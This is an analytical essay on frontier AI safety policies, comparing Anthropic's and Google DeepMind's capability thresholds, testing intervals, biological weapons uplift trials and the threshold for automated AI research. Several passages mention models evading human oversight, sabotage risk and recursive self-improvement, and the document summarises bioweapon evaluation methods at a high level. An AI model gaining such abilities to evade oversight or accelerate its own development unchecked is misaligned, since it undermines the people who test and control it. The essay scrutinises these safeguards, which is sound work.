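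In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. It said that existing techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while models' abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. This seems the most serious of the four findings, because readers would naturally have assumed that the tests were designed to establish the margin, even though Anthropic had said in version 1.0 only that it would "aim" for a factor of six.

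Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with ones it thought were better, without updating the policy first. The policy was ambiguous about whether the change required an update.

An outsider could have noticed little of this. The policy listed the original autonomy tasks, so a reader could have spotted their replacement if Anthropic described the new ones when it published results. A reader would have needed the completion dates of two successive rounds of testing to catch the delay, and version 1.0 did not require Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic recorded the gaps in elicitation in an internal report. Only someone who knew how Anthropic had designed its tests could have told that one set did not establish the margin. Anyone could see the longer interval, because Anthropic wrote it into the next version of the policy.

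### How far a model can move in six months

Whether six months is too long depends on how fast effective compute grows. Two rates will do as illustrations, and neither is an estimate of actual progress. One is 9 times a year. The other is 81 times a year, which packs two years of the slower growth into one, the kind of speed-up that Anthropic uses to define its threshold for automated AI research. Half a year's growth is the square root of a year's:

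√9 = 3 and √81 = 9

At the slower rate, a model that narrowly misses triggering a test has three times as much effective compute by the next test, which is within the sixfold margin. At the faster rate, it has nine times as much and is well past the danger level.

| Illustrative growth per year | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time to use up a sixfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9.8 months |
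| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times | 4.9 months |

A six-month interval between tests exhausts the margin once effective compute grows more than 6² = 36 times a year. With a three-month interval, growth would have to exceed 6⁴, or about 1,300 times a year. Anthropic doubled the interval in response to a trivial lapse, and this used up far more of the margin than the lapse had. Testing three days late adds about 2% to effective compute at the slower growth rate and 4% at the faster one, whereas doubling the interval triples the possible growth between tests at the faster rate.

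These figures assume that only the passage of time triggers a test. The version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 still tied testing to computing power as well as time. With growth of 81 times a year, a rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase would trigger one after 3.8 months, while the model was still inside the margin. Time-based testing matters most for improvements that the compute count misses, such as better tools attached to a finished model, and Anthropic had introduced the three-month rule to catch those.

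### Alerts without a figure

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published in April. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes without protective measures. A model reaches the cyberattack level when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to increase expected harm "at severe scale".

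Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of these levels. In the February 2025 version, it defined the threshold as a warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The right gap between the two therefore depends on how often the tests happen, as it did for Anthropic. The 2026 glossary puts the alert "marginally earlier" than the critical level and gives no figure. Google DeepMind may base the alert on expert opinion as well as test results.

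The framework does not fix an interval between assessments either. Google DeepMind fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version again only if it finds that the model has gained enough ability to undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. An outsider therefore doesn't know how wide the gap is or how much progress it has to cover.

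When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If it finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may move the alert threshold instead. It may also move the threshold, or test more often, if fast progress makes the gap between the threshold and the critical level too small. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, since models will sometimes reach a cautious threshold while the risk is still acceptable. Anthropic's first policy allowed the same correction but required a public update before training resumed, which Google DeepMind's framework does not require.

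Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. The framework provides alert thresholds only for the critical levels, so it states no margin below a tracked level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

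### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google's models have set off alerts in two areas, cyberattacks and CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Alert reached | Alert not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert reached | Alert reached; critical level at first not ruled out |
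| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert reached | Alert not reached, under a revised method |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | Alert reached | Safeguards continued |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Approach to critical level not ruled out | Approach to critical level not ruled out, for biology |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders had no test results to examine at the time.

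Deep Think was the first model to reach Google DeepMind's CBRN alert threshold (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025). Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, though later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. The alert still failed to give advance notice, because no earlier model had set it off and, when Deep Think did, the testers could not tell whether the model was near the critical level or already there. For that model, the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level was smaller than the uncertainty in the tests.

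In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework and sharpened its definitions of the critical levels. Two months later, the company reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the new model did not reach the CBRN alert threshold under the revised framework, which it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in August, and Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA and showed no significant change on one about troubleshooting virology experiments. If the August alert was a false alarm, a higher threshold may well be right. But Google DeepMind published neither the old threshold nor the new one with this explanation, so an outsider cannot tell whether the new threshold is better calibrated or just looser. The company kept its CBRN safeguards in place as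 a precaution.

Google DeepMind also ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and did only limited extra testing on the final version. It had checked that the final version was not materially more capable, but any difference it missed would also reduce the margin.

On Google DeepMind's cyberattack benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version but completed none of the 13 in the second from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert level but not the critical level, and continued to apply safeguards. The scores give little indication of where the model stood between those levels, because the first set of challenges left almost no room to measure further improvement and the second was too hard for the model to complete any of them.

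ConductAtlas, a site that analyses technology companies' published policies, quotes Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reports a further rise in cyber ability and the same verdict. A model can therefore get steadily better at cyberattacks without any change in its official status. However, the alert did change the testing. ConductAtlas notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro went through additional cyber tests because its predecessor had reached the alert threshold.

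In the executive summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight. In 2025 the company had a category for models that it could not rule out being *at* a critical level, and it treated those as needing the safeguards for that level. An alert already means that a model is approaching a critical level, so the summary's wording leaves it unclear whether Argon had reached the alerts or whether the testers were unsure even of that.

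Google DeepMind responded more substantially than before, adding safeguards and a system for monitoring the model's actions when it works as an agent. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google limited access to trusted cyber defenders before wider availability and joined the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access.

### Two kinds of margin

Choosing a test score that leaves a given margin in compute requires a forecast of how ability will grow with compute. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80% of a set of tasks. A sixfold margin is about 2.6 doublings of effective compute. If each doubling adds 10 percentage points to the score, the test should trigger at 80 − 26 = 54%. If each doubling adds 20 points, it should trigger at 28%. If the ability appears suddenly, there may be no score that gives warning a factor of six in advance.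 Anthropic admitted that it could not make this forecast with confidence.

Setting a margin in test scores requires knowing how the scores relate to the danger. Google DeepMind has tried to establish this relationship for cyberattacks. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, such as reconnaissance and delivery, and asked one or two experts per attack what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of the work AI could automate and used the results to interpret its test scores. This is a sensible way to connect a benchmark to harm, although estimates from one or two experts per attack are weak evidence.

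The link is weaker for biological weapons. Google DeepMind treats the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, and it considers it an open question how test results relate to real-world risk, especially where hands-on laboratory skill matters. It also drew on preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Trials like this test the link directly, but they are slow, and this one used an older model than the one Google DeepMind was about to release.

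Both companies need both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic had to know which score meant danger before it could place a trigger a factor of six below it. Google DeepMind has to forecast progress if its alerts are to go off before the next assessment. Anthropic's figure was more useful to an assessor because it could be shown to be wrong. Anthropic's own review found that the tests in one domain had not been built to support the figure. Anyone can also calculate the growth rate at which it fails, which isn't possible with a phrase like "marginally earlier".

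Google DeepMind has not publicly justified the size of its margin, so trusting the margin means trusting the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, argues that overall judgements of this kind work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one whose leaders only want to look safe. He found the three major companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but noted that none would commit to anything. Outsiders could check the margin if Google DeepMind published the result that sets off each alert, the result it would regard as critical, and how much it expects models to improve between assessments.

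## Anthropic's biological weapons thresholds

Anthropic has published enough of its biological weapons tests and pass marks that a reader can trace a threshold from its wording to a number. Google DeepMind has not done this for its alerts. Getting from the wording to the number takes several steps, and at each one an assessor has to check whether what Anthropic measured still represents the danger it was concerned about.

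### From a sentence to a pass mark

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, sets a threshold called CBRN-3. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it.

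An appendix makes the comparison more definite. Anthropic imagines an attacker who has funding and up to a year but starts without specialised expertise. It measures how much more this person could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's. But Anthropic did not define "significantly" and admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. The appendix also refers to help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, while the main text uses "and", so a model that helped with only one stage might meet the appendix's threshold but not the main text's.

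The next step is the threat model, which describes who might do what with the model's help. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, its published report on the model's testing, Anthropic said it focused on biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It did not run its own tests for chemical weapons risks. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company.

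Anthropic then had to decide what stops a novice from succeeding. It assumed that making a weapon takes a long series of steps that require knowledge and skill and often go wrong, and that at least one step is a bottleneck. It was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill mattered compared with theory. The experts it surveyed generally thought laboratory skill was important, though some suspected that people exaggerate how much of a barrier it is.

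The remaining steps are to choose a safe proxy task, build a test around it and set a cutoff. The table follows one of Anthropic's tests, in which people wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

| Step | Anthropic's choice | What the choice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in words | Significant help for someone with basic training | How much help is significant |
| Threat model | Biological weapons with the largest consequences | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
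| Bottleneck | Knowledge and planning across the whole process | Hands-on skill |
| Proxy task | Draft a detailed plan in up to two days | Getting materials, doing the work, persisting for a year |
| Test | Compare small groups with and without the model | Differences too small for such groups to reveal |
| Pass mark | No more than 2.8 times the score of people without the model | Whether 2.8 times on paper means 2.8 times in reality |

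None of these choices is careless, but each one swaps a question that nobody can answer for one that somebody can.

### The tests behind ASL-3

Where it could, Anthropic tested versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. It also gave the models search and research tools and rewrote its prompts after studying their failures. It tested Claude Opus 4 alongside a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which makes the results easier to interpret.

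| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the mark | Above the mark |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.64 |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed mark | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
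| Uplift trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |

The two knowledge tests gave opposite results. Opus 4 scored far below the threshold on the 33 questions written by biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte, and slightly below two older Claude models. Anthropic put little trust in these scores because humans graded the answers. On the image questions, even the previous Claude model had beaten the experts' average, so the test could no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. An assessor can learn little from either result about whether a novice could use the model's knowledge.

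The long virology tasks come closer to that. The model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to design parts of a complex process, and the scores come from five attempts. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one task and scored between the two marks on the other. Sonnet 4 scored between the marks on both. Anthropic's rule for scores in that range was to evaluate further.

For the red-teaming, Deloitte's specialists questioned both models for three days and then wrote a report on whether releasing them without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They reported that both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Experts can follow up an interesting answer and notice dangers that nobody had written a question about. But their verdict is hard for others to reproduce, and it is about what an expert can get out of the model, while the threshold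 is about novices.

The uplift trial addressed the novice most directly. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft their plans. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. People without a model scored 25% on average, people with Opus 4 scored 63%, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%. The uplift is the ratio of the averages:

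63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

This is below 2.8, so Opus 4 technically passed the test. Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8 to rule the threshold out, and the arithmetic supports that judgment. With Opus 4's average at 63%, the ratio would reach 2.8 if the comparison group's average were 63 ÷ 2.8 = 22.5%, which is 2.5 points lower than it was. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points around each average. If that is the standard deviation in groups of about nine people, each average is uncertain by roughly 13 ÷ √9 ≈ 4.3 points, and a rough 95% range for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 times. The groups were too small to show whether Opus 4's true uplift was above or below 2.8.

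The upper mark had a different fault, which was that no score could reach it. The comparison group scored 25%, so five times its score would be 125%. Anthropic's alternative upper mark, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105%. Anthropic had taken its marks from an analysis of real-world risk and used similar ones for a written exercise, which it called a substantially weaker proxy. As a result, the trial could clear a model but could never have shown that one was over the threshold.

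Even so, in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with a trial of this kind.

### Acting without proof

Under version 2.2, to keep a model under the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, Anthropic had to present strong evidence that the model lacked the dangerous skills and a compelling case that it had considered the most likely and consequential threats. It also had to show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit the skills, and to forecast how much the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. If it could not do all this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

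Anthropic applied its ASL-3 measures to Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was unable to help a novice build a weapon. It had not found that the model could. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the measures as "a precautionary and provisional action". Campos had complained in 2023 that companies treated ignorance as reassurance, but in this case Anthropic's rule made ignorance a reason to act.

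The rule makes sense because applying ASL-3 too late is much worse than applying it too early. If Anthropic applies it too early, it spends money on security and its filters get in the way of some legitimate biologists, whereas a delay could leave many people with access to a model that can help them cause a pandemic. Waiting for proof would be reasonable only if the two mistakes were about equally bad.

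Anthropic decided that it had ruled out the threshold for Sonnet 4 and kept the model at ASL-2, although the results of both long virology tasks fell in the zone that called for more evaluation. The red-teaming and the uplift trial pointed towards safety, but the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion. An assessor who looks only at the activation of ASL-3 will see the rule working as written and miss how much judgement it left to Anthropic in the case of Sonnet 4.

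When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it also had to check that ASL-3 was enough. ASL-3's security measures are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The policy left these programmes out because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This seemed true of Opus 4, which did about as well as the previous Claude model on the harder biology tasks and which red-teamers thought unlikely to give experts substantial help with new weapons.

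### What novices did in a laboratory

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices did practical laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. The trial was designed mainly to measure how many people completed the whole series of tasks. Of those with models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person.

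This is the best available evidence on laboratory work, the step that Anthropic's written exercise leaves out, and it suggests that help with written tasks may not carry over to the lab. But so few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Even if models had truly multiplied the completion rate by 2.8, the figure Anthropic used as its mark, I roughly calculate that a trial of this size would have had only slightly better than an even chance of producing a statistically significant difference.

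In a post-hoc analysis outside the main test, Hong and colleagues also estimated that the models raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide interval. Such an analysis can detect progress that the all-or-nothing endpoint misses, but it deserves less weight because researchers who choose an analysis afterwards have more ways to find an effect.

It would be a mistake to read 2.53 and 1.4 as two measurements of the same quantity. One compares average marks for written plans and the other compares success in practical work. A made-up example shows how far apart such figures can be. Suppose that a process has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is

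0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

which is more than five times as high, although the model made each step only 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Now suppose instead that the model makes four steps certain and leaves the fifth impossible. A grader who averages the steps would award 80%, and the novice would still fail every time. In Anthropic's trial the people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Turning that 63% into a level of danger requires a view on which failures an attacker could later repair. Anthropic said that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

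Laboratory trials also have gaps. The tasks are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, participants don't have a year to keep trying, and results for novices don't show how much a model would help expert teams. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, the generation of Opus 4, so their result is some evidence that Anthropic activated ASL-3 before it needed to. That will often happen under a rule that requires safeguards until the danger can be ruled out. The result is weak evidence about the models of 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with those.

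The automated tests for the lower threshold have become less informative. In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below the 0.80 mark and below two earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric, rather than to a real loss of ability. That explanation is probably right, and it means the score partly measured how thoroughly a model writes. Anthropic now treats its leading models as over the lower threshold unless it has compelling evidence to the contrary.

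### A new wording for novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons that do not exist yet and people who already have expertise. The company has reworded it twice since Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains the first rewording, and the second came with version 3.3 on 26 May 2026.

| Version | Who gets the help | What the model must do | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
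| 2.2 (May 2025) | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | Not stated |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significantly help them to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team | Replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to new weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

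Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the wording from 3.3 and explains its terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. To meet the threshold, the model must enable such a team to do everything from designing an agent to deploying it, where the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Small" means hundreds, for example, and "otherwise" means in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. The 2026 versions cover only chemical and biological weapons, so the policy no longer has a threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons.

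Anthropic said it made the May change to "better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold is stricter in one respect and looser in another. It now covers a model that helps a team produce a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 by substituting for a specialist the team lacks. It no longer covers a model that significantly speeds up a team already capable of making something far worse, as long as the team still needs its specialist.

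The idea of replacing experts had also appeared earlier. Version 2.2 defined its higher threshold as the ability to raise people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. That is closer to the wording of version 3.3 than to that of 3.1, which supports Anthropic's claim that it was clarifying what it had always meant.

### How Mythos 5 could help and still fall short

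On 9 June 2026, two weeks after the change, Anthropic published its results for a new model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. By then Anthropic called its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and judged that the model did not cross CB-2.

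Under the new wording, a model can significantly help a team without replacing its specialists. For example, a team might work twice as fast with the model but still fail without its specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success, but cannot replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

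The strongest sign that it might came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a language model expert for 16 hours, using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Plans from two of the generalist teams beat those from all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

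Six teams are very few. If all six had been equally good and the ranking pure chance, generalists would have taken the top two places with probability

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

so the result does not show that generalists do better. It is harder to explain if the specialists kept a large advantage, which is the comparison that matters for CB-2. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Defending a crop is also a different task from making a weapon.

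Other results supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 did better than 90% of the human participants at predicting how unfamiliar biological sequences would perform, and better than three quarters of them at designing new ones. Several red-teamers said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. Anthropic regards the ability measured by the sequence tests as necessary for designing a weapon, but not sufficient.

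Against this, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new, and it favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also had poor strategic judgement, in that it often identified flaws in a plan but carried it out anyway, and it underestimated how errors build up over many steps. In a separate exercise, five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, drew up attack scenarios with the model's help. Scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every scenario. Anthropic could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so they might work better or worse than this evidence suggests.

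Anthropic added that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model takes both scientific and technical expertise. Needing both kinds of expertise is a good reason to doubt that a novice could use Mythos 5, but a weaker reason to doubt that the team CB-2 describes could, because that team has money and recent PhDs and could also hire technical help. Anthropic also expected better software and prompting to reduce some of the model's faults, including invented citations.

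### The case against the verdict

One objection concerns the new wording and when Anthropic introduced it. Under Version 3.1, from April, the test was whether a model could significantly help threat actors, and in June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift them. Under the April wording, Anthropic could have denied that the model met the higher threshold only by arguing that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19. It changed the wording 14 days before it published the results, when it was probably already testing the model. The dates do not show that the results prompted the change, and the new wording's resemblance to the 2025 definition is evidence against it. Even so, the change made the next verdict easier to defend.

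A more serious objection, under either wording, is that the burden of proof has changed. In 2025 Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes the model has crossed. In 2026 Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, placed Mythos 5 near the border and thought that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. That evidence does not rule the threshold out, so Mythos 5 would have counted as over it by the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4. In the same system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as over CB-1 because it lacked compelling evidence to the contrary, but as under CB-2 on the balance of the evidence.

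The phrase "a few areas" is also a problem. CB-2 refers to recruiting *one* of a small number of specialists. If a team lacks only one expert, and that expert's field is one of the few where the model can substitute, the model has removed the barrier for that team, even if it would be a poor replacement for experts in other fields. Anthropic seems to read the threshold as requiring the model to replace experts more broadly. The text permits that reading but doesn't require it.

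In Anthropic's favour, it added protections despite the verdict. Fable 5 has new filters that detect requests for advanced biological research and pass them to an older, weaker model, and Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted users access to the full capability. For a model over CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and it did much of this for Fable 5. The plan also includes identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and giving policymakers recommendations for detecting them.

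Because of the verdict, Anthropic avoided a comparison with its own advice to developers whose models are over CB-2. It recommends that they make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic could not have made that argument in June. It admitted that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing the biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It kept its ASL-3 security, which in 2025 had not covered attacks by such states because Anthropic assumed the model would not meaningfully help them. That assumption had become hard to defend with Mythos 5.

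Anthropic answered that it did not think such states were prioritizing theft, or that the risk was higher than for other models already on the market. It rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. Anthropic fell short of its own recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

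In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the next version, Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

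## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that take over the work of its researchers. If AI does enough of that work, each better model may help produce the next one sooner, and models may improve faster than the company can test them or build safeguards. Researchers call the extreme case, in which an AI system develops its own successor without human help, recursive self-improvement. Faster progress would also use up the policy's other safety margins sooner.

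Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times since March 2025. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold as currently worded, although it did not think its newest released model had met it.

### From junior researchers to the pace of progress

In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explained how the company had reduced them.

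By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below even the lower level. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling it out confidently took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That commitment was sensible because it meant the safety work no longer depended on an unreliable test.

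Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a different standard, whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of capabilities and said that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. That may be true of what Anthropic had intended, but readers who thought the standard referred to researchers' productivity had been expecting a much lower threshold.

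*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, gives the current wording of the threshold. A model meets it if it could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, compared both with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. In this second case, automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

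| Wording | What meets it | Why it is easier to trigger | Why it is harder to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, lower level (March 2025) | Full automation of entry-level research work | Only junior work counts, and overall progress need not speed up | The automation has to be complete |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | No job has to be fully automated, and a reader could take it to mean doubled productivity | Under the stricter reading, overall progress has to speed up |
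| 3.1 to 3.4 (from April 2026) | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one | Doubled productivity is not enough, and AI must plausibly explain much of the doubling |

Replacing all research staff is a far higher standard than automating entry-level work. A model could do everything a new graduate does and still be bad at choosing which experiments to run. The cost condition raises the standard further, since a model that did all the work at ten times the price of the staff would not qualify. Anthropic was therefore likely to reach the doubling part of the threshold first.

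### Why twice the pace means 81 times

Growth in effective compute multiplies from year to year, so doubling its pace has a larger effect than the word suggests. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective compute then grows

3 × 3 = 9 times

in one year. Fitting two years of that growth into one gives 9 × 9 = 81 times, whereas doubling the yearly multiple would give only 18.

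The same figures show why a doubling of researchers' productivity would fall short. Suppose that twice the productivity makes algorithms improve twice as fast, so that they contribute 3² = 9 in a year. Computing power still grows threefold, because it depends on chips, electricity and money. The total is

3 × 9 = 27 times

which is what a year and a half would normally bring, since 9^1.5 = 27. If the growth of computing power does not change, algorithms have to contribute 81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³, so they have to improve at three times their usual pace.

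Even assuming that doubling productivity doubles algorithmic progress is generous. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, and the researcher finishes only 1.8 times as many projects. More projects would also compete for the same computers, and the extra ideas may be worse than the ones researchers would have tried anyway.

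This gap has appeared at Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR, after investigating the company's internal data for 11 weeks, estimated that the pace of progress had only about doubled. It considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. But even if staff overstated their productivity by a factor of five, AI had still more than doubled it. Under the reading that Anthropic ruled out in April, the company would probably have passed its threshold months before November.

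### A test with Epoch's index

Anthropic's wording does not specify how to measure progress. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The index is public and covers models from every leading company. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so double that pace would be about 28 to 30 points a year.

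OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 a year, which is slightly more than the trend and a little over half of what a doubling requires. The threshold was still a long way off if the test is treated as a simple rule with a pass mark.

The answer depends on the baseline, however. Epoch found that the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. If it rose about 15 points a year after that, it rose about 8 points a year before (15 ÷ 1.9). Twice that is 16, so the pace from GPT-5 to Astra would just count as a doubling. A less careful choice of dates gives an even lower baseline. In Epoch's table of leading models, the best score rose only 6.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, or just over 4 points a year.

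Anthropic's current wording suggests the higher baseline, since it refers to the fastest extended progress made without much help from AI. Version 3.0 referred to progress from 2018 to 2024, most of which came before the speed-up. An assessor using the same index scores could therefore find that the threshold was met under only one of the two wordings.

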